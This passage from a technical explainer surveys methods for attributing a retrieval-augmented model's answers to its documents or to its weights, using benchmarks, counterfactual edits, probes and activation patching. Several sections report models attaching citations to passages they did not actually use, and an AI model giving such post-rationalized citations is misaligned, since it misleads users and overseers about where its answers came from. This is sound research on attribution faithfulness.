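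*Cross-model context attribution consistency* (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the segments before and after fine-tuning. It measures how much the two rankings overlap in their top one, top two, top three segments and so on, with each overlap counting half as much as the one before. Identical rankings score 1, and swapping only the top two segments lowers the score to 0.5.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
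|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

By the formula, two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.32, so several of these results are close to chance. Both versions of each model were given the same segments and questions, so most of the ranking depended on what the model had learned. The *attribution preservation score* (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, and no method exceeded 0.48.

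The last measure, *source separation precision* (SSP), is the share of segments that a method traces to the right collection. Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly with no context and the original model got wrong. The methods produce scores, not labels, so the researchers had to add a rule to convert them. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment counted as "context" if it had at least an equal share of the total positive score, and as "weights" otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also used a run without documents, and the better the model did in that run, the higher a segment had to score to count as "context".

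The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama, while guessing would be right half the time. The labeling rules are crude, since the highest-scoring segment always counts as "context" if its score is positive, however small its effect. But on the two smaller models, the researchers also tried every possible cutoff for the scores and still got results near 0.5.

Overdetermination explains most of this. The fine-tuned model could answer all of the selected questions from its weights, so it didn't need any of the six segments. Removing a segment should make little difference, whether or not the model had trained on it. The closed-book run can't separate the two kinds of segment, because it gives one number for the whole answer, not one per segment.

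TokenShapley needs a different explanation because it compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context. Its scores changed little after fine-tuning, while the other three methods' scores generally fell. It still couldn't separate the two collections, presumably because a relevant passage resembles the answer whether or not the model has seen that passage.

The experiment has limits beyond its narrow subject. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all the original ones, and facts learned this way may not behave like facts learned in pretraining. Trinh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because the pretraining data of public models isn't available to check, which also means that a segment labeled as new may contain facts the model already knew. They describe the SSP questions and answers as coming from the fine-tuning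 data, so the models may have learned some answers directly rather than from the passages. The labels record which collection a segment came from, so they don't establish whether the model used that segment or its memory for a particular answer.

### Is a low score wrong?

Arguably, the methods are working correctly. If the assistant would have answered 1889 without the brochure, 0 is the right score for measuring what the brochure's text changed. *ContextCite* takes this position, and says that low scores for supporting passages may surprise users but follow from measuring cause instead of support.

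Trinh and colleagues hold that a segment which contributes to a correct answer should keep its score after the model learns the same content. No accurate measure of the segment's effect could meet this standard, because fine-tuning changes the effect. Low consistency is therefore weak evidence against ContextCite as a measure of what removal does. In their tests on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite's predictions for random removals had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual results on Llama.

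The reply is much less convincing when people use the scores to decide where an answer came from. A museum that sees a score of 0 can conclude that withdrawing the brochure won't change this answer from this model, but not that the brochure is irrelevant or that the model ignored it. When Abbas and colleagues altered facts in the documents to find out which source a model had followed, leave-one-out scores predicted the result with an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

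## Changing a fact in the documents to see which source the model follows

We can test whether the museum's original model takes the year from the brochure or from its weights by changing 1889 to 1862 in the brochure and asking again. If the assistant answers 1862, the year came from the brochure, and if it still answers 1889, the year probably came from the weights. Removing the brochure wouldn't show which source the model had used, because its weights would still supply 1889.

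Abbas and colleagues call this *counterfactual value substitution*. It can work even when an answer is overdetermined, because after the edit the documents and the weights no longer supply the same answer.

### Earlier tests with false passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. In one example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

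They measured this with the *memorization ratio*:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of edited questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 20/70, or 29%. Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early Google model, on real search queries. Its ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in training, and 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Training the model on edited passages cut the 27.1% ratio to 1.9%.

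Swapping a name can leave a passage that makes little sense. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) instead used ChatGPT to write new evidence for a false answer, such as a passage presenting Jeff Dean as chief scientist of DeepMind. These passages were more coherent than ones with swapped names.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how far the document's value was from the true one. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It answered 45 mg when the document was edited to say 45 mg, but 20 mg when the document was edited to say 300 mg. Across 1,294 questions, models followed a document less often the further its value was from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their own answer. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the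 document was wrong, it gave the document's value 60.8% of the time.

### Labeling a claim by the value that returns

These experiments measured which source wins a disagreement. Abbas and colleagues used the same kind of edit to label where individual claims come from. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. Skip the case if the number is also in the question.
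2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles. By default, a year moves by 18 to 40 years.
3. Ask the same question again.
4. If the new answer contains the false value, label the claim as coming from the context. If it contains the original value, label it as coming from memory. If it contains neither, discard the case.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, so that answer is labeled "context". When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still answered 1977, the film's real date, so that answer is labeled "memory".

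The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. Each model answered 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers. The models received five retrieved passages with each question. About 70% of the answers contained a suitable number, and the researchers discarded 19% to 24% of those cases as undetermined.

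| Model | From memory / labeled claims | Rate | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 / 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 / 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 / 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 / 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

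The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. The rate generally rises with size within the Qwen family, but a model's family affects the rate at least as much as its size does. Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The rate also depends on how far the researchers moved the date.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
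|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a date that is 150 years off, so the smallest change probably gives the fairest estimate. Prompting also affects the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

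### Does the rate keep rising with size?

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a simpler test on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of their prompts asserts that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often, though the size of the effect varied between model families. Small models did so less often partly because they remember fewer facts. Several could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt. Rephrasing the question could also change one model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more.

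The largest models don't seem to follow this trend. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before questions to commercial models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false answer about 98% of the time, almost as often for well-known subjects as for obscure ones. When he told them to use their own knowledge instead, with the same sentence still in the prompt, they adopted the false answer only 6% to 12% of the time. Whether these models follow memory or context seems to depend much more on the instructions than on model size.

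Abbas and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters because their detection methods need probabilities that commercial services don't provide. Substituting a fact requires only the text of the answers, so the same test could measure the rate on a commercial model.

The measured rates also cover only claims that contain a number. Longer explanations and lists contain fewer suitable numbers. Two datasets of that kind yielded only four and three claims from memory, too few to compare with the ASQA results.

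### A model that noticed the edits

Qwen2.5-14B often gave an answer that the procedure was not designed to handle. In one case, the edited passages gave 2029 as the year the television series *Jersey Shore* ended. The model repeated the date, with citations, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its answers with a suitable number, the 14B model reported the false value, stated the value it remembered, and objected to the source. Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once, and the smaller models never. About four-fifths of the 140 cases involved an ordinary year, so impossible future dates do not explain the behavior. Even when the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, the 14B model objected in 43 cases.

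They count these answers as coming from the context because the model states the value given in the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither figure describes these answers well, because they combine a date from the passages with doubt from the weights.

Human readers found these cases confusing too. Three annotators judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the labels, and their majority verdict agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators chose "memory" where the label was "context", usually because the model had followed the passage while objecting to it.

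### The year left in the title

In an earlier round, human checkers found a more serious problem. The researchers had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text, and a model could copy 2016 from the title. The procedure would then attribute the claim to memory, although the model had read the year in the context.

For 31% to 95% of the claims originally labeled as memory, depending on the model and dataset, the true value was still visible in a title or the question. The researchers corrected the procedure and measured five conditions again.

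| Model | Questions | Original rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI (lists of answers) | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 (long explanations) | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |

The error roughly doubled the rates on ASQA and distorted those on the other two datasets even more. It also made the results look more consistent than they were. All five uncorrected figures fall between 12% and 22%, so the researchers first thought the finding was stable.

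The museum would have the same problem, and a search for "1889" would not find it. After we change the year in the brochure, the catalogue entry still has its exhibition code, and the key in the system prompt still maps that code to 1889. An assistant could work out the year from those two sources, and we would wrongly label the answer as remembered.

### Citations chosen after the answer

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the context. These citations are clearly wrong in the edited test, because no passage still contains the remembered value.

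van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, suggest why this happens. They examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and found that its decision to cite a document depends heavily on whether a name from the question also appears in the document. The model can make that decision in parallel with producing the answer. A brochure that mentions the Eiffel Tower might therefore earn a citation whatever year it gives.

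Wallat and colleagues had earlier tested for post-rationalized citations by planting the model's own words in other passages. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase it had attached a citation to, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to the end of another passage, and asked the question again. The bare phrase is not evidence for anything, so a model that now cites the altered passage is probably matching words.

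The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that measures how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

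This happened for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three datasets drawn from Wikipedia and for 2.9% on one drawn from other web pages. Those figures are for relevant passages that the model had not cited for the claim, where the control rate is zero. For altered passages that the model already cited for a different sentence, the rate is 79% to 90% if we count any citation to the passage anywhere in the answer. That isn't evidence that the planted words attract citations, because the experimenters chose passages that the model already cited, so the rate without the planted words is 100%.

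They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. That isn't surprising, since the rewards did not depend on whether the model cited the passage it had used.

Changing a value tests the model's answer, while planting words tests its citation. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article both times and changed only the citation. The cartoon summary also contains the planted words afterward, so the model was arguably following its instruction to answer from the passages. For both reasons, the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found and the 15.7% for Llama measure different things.

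### Checking support doesn't reveal the source

The usual way to check a citation is to have another model judge whether the cited passage implies the claim. This tests whether the passage supports the claim, so with unedited documents it can't show whether the claim came from the passage or from the model's weights.

Abbas and colleagues tried four such checkers on the edited passages. The checkers' AUROC averaged 0.53 across the six models, barely better than guessing. The researchers think this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written.

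That explanation doesn't fit their own test. After the edit, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory cases, but did for 96.5% of the cited claims from the context. A plain search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The main checker rated the memory claims as slightly better supported, so it apparently failed to detect the difference in numbers. The argument that support can't reveal the source still holds for unedited documents, but it rests on logic rather than on this result.

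### Ten methods on the same claims

Repeating every question with false documents is slow, so an operator would rather detect remembered claims from the original run. The researchers compared ten ways to do this, and for most of them they reimplemented the quantity that a published method computes.

| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far the context shifts the probabilities at the disputed token | 0.789 | 0.671–0.900 |
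| Localized contrast | How much the context reduces uncertainty at the disputed token | 0.788 | 0.697–0.877 |
| ConSens | How much the context lowers the sentence's perplexity | 0.699 | 0.619–0.751 |
| Sufficiency | Whether a passage alone makes the claim likely | 0.674 | 0.596–0.807 |
| Sentence likelihood | Likelihood averaged over the whole sentence | 0.669 | 0.596–0.725 |
| Leave-one-out, summed | Total effect of removing each passage | 0.615 | 0.552–0.679 |
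| Leave-one-out, largest | Largest effect of removing one passage | 0.613 | 0.541–0.667 |
| Necessity | Whether the claim depends on a passage | 0.594 | 0.521–0.692 |
| Support check | Whether a passage implies the claim | 0.514 | 0.452–0.553 |
| TrustMargin | Whether to prefer the retrieved answer to the remembered one | 0.462 | 0.380–0.525 |

The two best methods use only the token where the values differ. *ConSens* (2025) makes a similar comparison over a longer stretch of the answer, leaving out words that also appear in the question. Its score is 2/(1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r compares the answer's perplexity with and without the context. The score approaches 1 when the context makes the answer much more likely. But only one of the roughly dozen tokens in a sentence contains the disputed year, so averaging weakens the signal.

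*TrustMargin* (2026) chooses between an answer written with the documents and one written without them. To choose, it adds a score for whether the retrieved answer is compatible with the model's memory to half of a score for how closely the evidence fits the question. Such a rule can work well without identifying whether an answer already given came from the weights or the documents.

The researchers also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random removals per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, no better than guessing, probably because the weights or another passage could often supply the same value.

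### Why the comparison needs a run without context

The localized contrast uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose each year is a single token. The museum's original model gives 1889 a probability of 0.9 and one other year 0.1, with or without the brochure. A model that never learned the date gives ten years a probability of 0.1 each without the brochure, and the same 0.9 and 0.1 as the original model with it.

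| Model | Entropy without context | Entropy with the brochure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Doesn't know the date | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits | 2.85 bits |

With the brochure in the context, the two models are equally confident, and their probabilities distinguish them only in the run without it. The measurements follow the same pattern. On the five larger models, entropy at the disputed token had an AUROC of 0.683 to 0.833 without the context and 0.457 to 0.578 with it. The smallest model had just six memory claims, so its figures mean little. These measurements cover only the output probabilities, and the model's hidden states might carry more information.

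The test was also easier than real use because the number to examine was given in advance. A real detector would have to scan every number in the answer. Scanning every number lowered the entropy method's AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668 on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Knowledge, not use

Low uncertainty or a correct answer without the context shows only that the model has learned the fact. The full counts for Qwen2.5-7B show how often it followed the passages anyway.

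| | Followed the edited passage | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value without documents | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

The model was more than four times as likely to make a claim from memory when it knew the fact (13.2% against 2.9%). But a detector that flagged every known fact as coming from memory would be wrong in 191 of 220 cases. The localized method's AUROC fell to 0.651 on known facts, so it is weakest where the source is most in doubt.

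*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that tests of this kind conflate where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict. The assistant may have copied 1889 from the original brochure, yet answer from memory when the date in the brochure is changed to 1862. The test would then label the original answer "memory", although it came from the brochure. The reverse can happen if the assistant originally answered from memory but follows the brochure once the two disagree.

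Abbas and colleagues accept much of this, and suggest that "resistance to contradicting evidence" is a better name for what they measure. In ordinary use, retrieved documents mostly agree with what the model would answer without them, so there is no conflict. A museum can learn from the test which source its assistant would follow if the brochure had a misprint, but when both sources give the same year, it still can't be sure which one supplied the answer.

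### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose a system warns readers about claims that it suspects came from memory. Let p be the *precision*, meaning the share of warnings that are right, and let c be the cost of missing a remembered claim, counted in false warnings. A right warning saves c and a wrong one costs 1, so the average gain per warning is

p × c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if p > 1/(1 + c). More than half of the warnings have to be right if the two errors are equally bad, and more than a quarter if missing a remembered claim is three times as bad as the other error.

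Even a fairly good detector can fall short of this when remembered claims are rare. If 82 of 1,000 claims (8.2%) came from memory, a detector that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other 918 would give 49 right warnings and 184 wrong ones, a precision of 21%. Those rates are roughly what an AUROC of 0.79 allows. At c = 3, the right warnings have a benefit of 147 and the wrong ones do 184 in harm, so it would be better to give no warnings. At c = 5, the benefit rises to 245 and exceeds the harm. If only 1.2% of claims came from memory, the same detector would have a precision of 3.5%.

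In the tests, precision never exceeded 0.45, so warnings gave no net benefit on any of the six models when both errors were weighted equally. At c = 3, warnings reduced the total weighted error by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, by less than 8% on two other models, and not at all on the remaining three. The largest reduction was 46%, also on Qwen2.5-14B, but it required c = 5 and warnings on 35% of the claims.

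## Reading the source from the model's internal activity

When the brochure is in the context, output probabilities can't show whether the museum's original model got 1889 from the brochure or from its weights. The calculations that produce those probabilities might still differ between the two cases, and anyone who runs an open model can record them.

Most language models are a stack of *layers*, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, the model keeps a *hidden state*, a list of numbers (4,096 in this model) that every layer reads and adds to. The *attention heads* in a layer bring in information from earlier tokens, such as a date in a brochure. The layer's *MLP* is a small network that works on one token at a time, and many researchers think that a model's MLPs store most of its facts. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the MLP neurons they studied without changing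 a model's predictions much, which is a reason to doubt that heads supply the context's share of an answer and MLPs supply the rest.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a hidden state h and computes

p = σ(v·h + b)

where the numbers in v and b come from training on labeled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. Here, p is the probability that the answer came from the weights.

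### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers need examples whose source they already know. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave a model a false statement, such as that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, then asked about the same fact and labeled the answer's source according to the value the model gave. They tested probes on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, using kinds of facts that the probes had not seen in training. The highest accuracy was 87%, on Pythia-1.4B. A control probe at the first token of the prompt, which comes before anything false, did no better than guessing.

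The probes did better than chance as early as the false word ("Japan"), before the model had reached the question. The model had not yet used either source to answer, so the probes were predicting which source it would use.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer object to conflict-based labels and build AttriWiki, a set of examples in which only one source is available at a time. For example, given a Wikipedia passage about the Battle of Evesham, fought in 1265, they first ask the model in three different ways who was king of England at the time. If it answers "Henry III" even once, they count the name as known. GPT-4o-mini then deletes every mention of him from the passage and adds an unfinished sentence that calls for his name, so the model has to supply it from its weights. If the model fails all three times, the name stays in the passage,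 where the model can read it, and GPT-4o-mini deletes a different name so that a gap in the text doesn't reveal the label.

This gave them 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models. Their main probe reads a blend of all the layers,

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and the proportions α_ℓ are learned and add up to 1. They tested it on articles that did not appear in its training data. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance over the two labels and here is close to plain accuracy.

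| Model | Last layer only | All layers | All layers, read at the end of the name | Passage text, no hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.663 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.675 |

The first two score columns use the hidden state at the first token of the answer. The last column gives the score of the better of two classifiers that saw only the passage. These classifiers beat guessing because passages about well-known facts use somewhat different words, but wording alone doesn't explain the probe's results.

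A probe is also cheap to run. It needs no second run without documents, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

### What the probe detects

In AttriWiki, the model knew every answer that came from its weights and none that came from the context, and only the answers from the context have their words in the passage. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the model knows the answer, or whether the answer's words are in the prompt, without detecting which source the model used.

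Brink and colleagues also tested the probe on two other sets of questions, and it was right 92% to nearly 100% of the time. The questions from SQuAD came with passages and were all ones the models could not answer alone, while those from WebQuestions had no passages. These results are weak evidence that the probe works, since a detector that answered "context" when there was a passage and "weights" when there wasn't would get every question right.

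Their other controls are more useful. All of them use facts that the model could already recall.

| What the probe might really detect | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains a passage | Add an unrelated passage | Labeled "weights" 92% of the time |
| The answer's words are in the prompt | Add an unrelated passage that contains them | 72% correct |
| The model knows the fact | Add a passage that states the fact | Labeled "context" 87% of the time |

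The first and third explanations clearly fail. The second may be partly right, because the probe's accuracy on Llama fell to 72% when the answer's words appeared in an unrelated passage. The accuracy of a more complex probe, which used a small neural network instead of the weighted sum, fell to 54%, so it had apparently learned to detect repeated words.

On the contradiction test of Tighidet and colleagues, where every prompt contains a false answer, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on the three models without retraining. The probe designed for that test scored 0.64 to 0.76. The first probe did badly on facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki barely covers. On Mistral, it scored 0.37 on those facts, about what one would get by giving every example the same label.

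These results could all be explained by a probe that detects only whether the passage states the answer the model is about to give. Such a probe would output "weights" for an unrelated passage and "context" for a passage that gives the fact. When the passage contradicts the model's memory, it states only one of the two possible answers, so checking whether it states the model's answer also identifies the source. The probe would mislabel the source only when the passage states the answer but the model takes it from memory anyway.

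The museum needs to detect this case, but the experiments have no independent label for it to check the probe against. The 87% in the table is how often the probe output "context", and it is unknown how often that was correct. If the assistant got 1889 from its weights and the brochure also gave it, the probe might still output "context". It would then be detecting that the brochure supports the answer, which a reader can check without looking inside the model.

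The labels may still have some practical value. The models made more mistakes when the probe's label didn't match the source a question called for. They made up to about 70% more when they seemed to rely on an unrelated passage, and about 30% more when they seemed to rely on memory even though the answer was in the passage. This is a correlation, and many wrong answers had the expected label.

### How a model attaches a citation

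Van Dort and Heuss found that Llama 3.1 8B relies on name matching when it cites documents. This matching is one internal signal of whether a document fits the question. They established this with an intervention, which can show that a signal affects the output, whereas a probe only shows that the signal can be read from the model's internal activity.

Their technique, *activation patching*, runs the model on two prompts, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. One prompt had a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and the other had an irrelevant one. Both asked for the capital of Uganda. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation instead of ending the sentence, and scored each patch as

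(preference after the patch − preference without the relevant document) / (preference with it − preference without it)

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Copying the hidden state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question has the same words in both prompts. The hidden state already encoded that the document mentions the name. Heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 build on this information, and later layers turn it into a decision about whether to cite. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, but restoring a single head recovered only 10% to 30%, so the decision seems to require several conditions at once.

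If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, we would expect the hidden state at the answer to be among the most important parts of the process that produces the citation. It wasn't, so the researchers think the model can decide on a citation in parallel with its answer. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so answering and citing may still share some parts. They also studied only one model, with one document at a time.

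Making the parts they had found 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones, with little effect on the answers. This gives an operator some control over when citations appear, but a citation added this way is no better evidence of where the answer came from. On HotpotQA, where a model had to cite every necessary document and no others, adjusting the same parts raised the success rate from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

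### A direction for context or memory

Activation patching can also change which source an answer follows. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and an instruction either to ignore it or to rely on it alone. A model passed only if it answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B did this about 90% of the time.

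The researchers then patched activity between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Replacing the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16, at the last token of the prompt, was enough to switch the answer. The answer appeared only around layer 24, so the middle layers seem to determine which source the model follows before it retrieves the answer.

They suspected that a single number might hold this decision. Let u be a list of 4,096 numbers with length 1, which we can think of as a direction among all possible hidden states. The matrix P = uuᵀ picks out the part of a hidden state that lies along u. If h_t is the hidden state in the run being changed and h_s is the one from the run with the opposite instruction, the patched state is

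h̃ = (I − P)h_t + P·h_s

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a hidden state as it is. The first term keeps everything in h_t except its part along u, and the second puts in the part from h_s. Minder and colleagues searched for the u that most reliably made the model give the other run's answer.

Once they had u, they could leave out both the second run and the instruction, and set the number directly:

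h̃ = (I − P)h_t + c·u

As a simplified example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 5), and u is (1, 0). Setting c to 6 changes the state to (6, 5), and setting c to −6 changes it to (−6, 5). In the experiments with Llama, a c of 6 made the model follow the context, and a c of −6 made it follow its memory.

Setting this one number in layer 16 gave the right pair of answers 83% of the time in the fine-tuned model, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same u worked 73% of the time in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had no training on the task and did much worse when given written instructions. In the base model, it never worked without examples in the prompt, but it worked well with ten. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

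This is much better evidence that the signal affects the choice of source than a probe's accuracy is. If the museum's brochure gives 1887, turning the number up should produce 1887 and turning it down should produce 1889. But when the brochure is correct, both settings produce 1889, so the answer can't confirm that the setting worked.

Reading a single number, without changing it, is not enough to tell the museum which source the model used, according to *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025). Across cases where the sources agreed, where they conflicted, and where the answer needed both, the values overlapped and clustered around 0. If positive means context and negative means memory, a value near 0 could mean that both sources contributed or that neither did.

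They therefore used two directions at right angles, u_c for context and u_p for memory, so that P = u_c u_cᵀ + u_p u_pᵀ and any hidden state can be written as

h = (I − P)h + (u_c·h)u_c + (u_p·h)u_p

Let c and p now be the absolute values of u_c·h and u_p·h. Equal contributions from both sources might give (2, 2), and no contribution from either would give (0, 0). For longer texts, however, the researchers convert the scores into shares, c/(c + p) and p/(c + p), so (2, 2) and (0.1, 0.1) both become (0.5, 0.5). Because the shares always add up to 1, each determines the other, and the pair again can't distinguish contributions from both sources from hardly any contribution from either.

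On Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, Islam and colleagues found that answers leaned toward the context direction when the sources conflicted and toward the memory direction when they agreed. The AttriWiki probe gave nearly the opposite result when the sources agreed, labeling 87% of answers "context". Both results could be right, because the probe's passages state the answer word for word, while many of Islam and colleagues' questions call for common sense. But without an independent record of each answer's source, we can't tell whether the models behaved differently or one of the methods is wrong.

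Researchers could combine the methods by setting Minder and colleagues' number to "memory" on questions where both sources give the same answer, then checking whether the probe's label changes. If the label stayed at "context" while the model was answering from memory, the probe would be detecting only that the context supports the answer. None of these studies reports such a test.

Islam and colleagues tested their directions by setting both scores by hand. In 83% to 96% of cases, the model then gave the same answer as it did under a written instruction. In another test, Llama made unsupported statements in 243 of 450 responses, and lowering the memory score and raising the context score cut this to 193. The directions can therefore change a model's behavior, but the shares would probably be a poor guide to the source of any one response, because the average share for memory was 0.54 in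 responses with unsupported statements and 0.51 in the others.

### Which heads and layers respond to a passage

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, start from the outside, by removing one sentence at a time, and then look for the parts of the model that react. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares all the probabilities at each token of the response, where ordinary leave-one-out scoring looks only at the probability of the words the model wrote:

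score(d) = Σ JSD(P_t, Q_t)

Here P_t and Q_t are the model's probabilities for token t with the full context and without sentence d, and the sum runs over the response. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 bit for distributions that share no possible outcomes. Suppose that removing the brochure lowers the probability of 1889 from 0.9 to 0.1, and that the same other year gets the remaining probability in each case. The divergence is then 0.53 bits. It is 0 for the museum's original model, which gives 1889 the same probability with or without the brochure.

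Across three sets of questions and four small models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, the top-scoring sentence matched the correct one about 10.7% more often than with earlier methods. The correct sentence is the one the dataset's creators marked as containing the answer, so the test measures whether a sentence supports the answer, although the method is meant to find which sentence caused it. If a model answered from memory, attributing its answer to the marked sentence would be wrong, but the test would count it as correct.

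As with leave-one-out, a passage the model used still scores close to 0 when another passage or the weights could replace it. So when every score is close to 0, reporting that the model used no passage, as Li and colleagues recommend, goes too far.

To find the responsible parts, the study uses the *logit lens*, which converts the output of each head and MLP into word probabilities as if it were the model's final output. It then computes the same divergence between the probabilities with and without the most important sentence. The heads whose outputs change most are mainly in the higher layers, and the MLPs whose outputs change most are in the middle and higher layers. This only partly matches the other studies, which place the choice of source and much of the citation decision in the middle layers. The difference makes sense if the middle layers select a source and the later ones write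 out its content.

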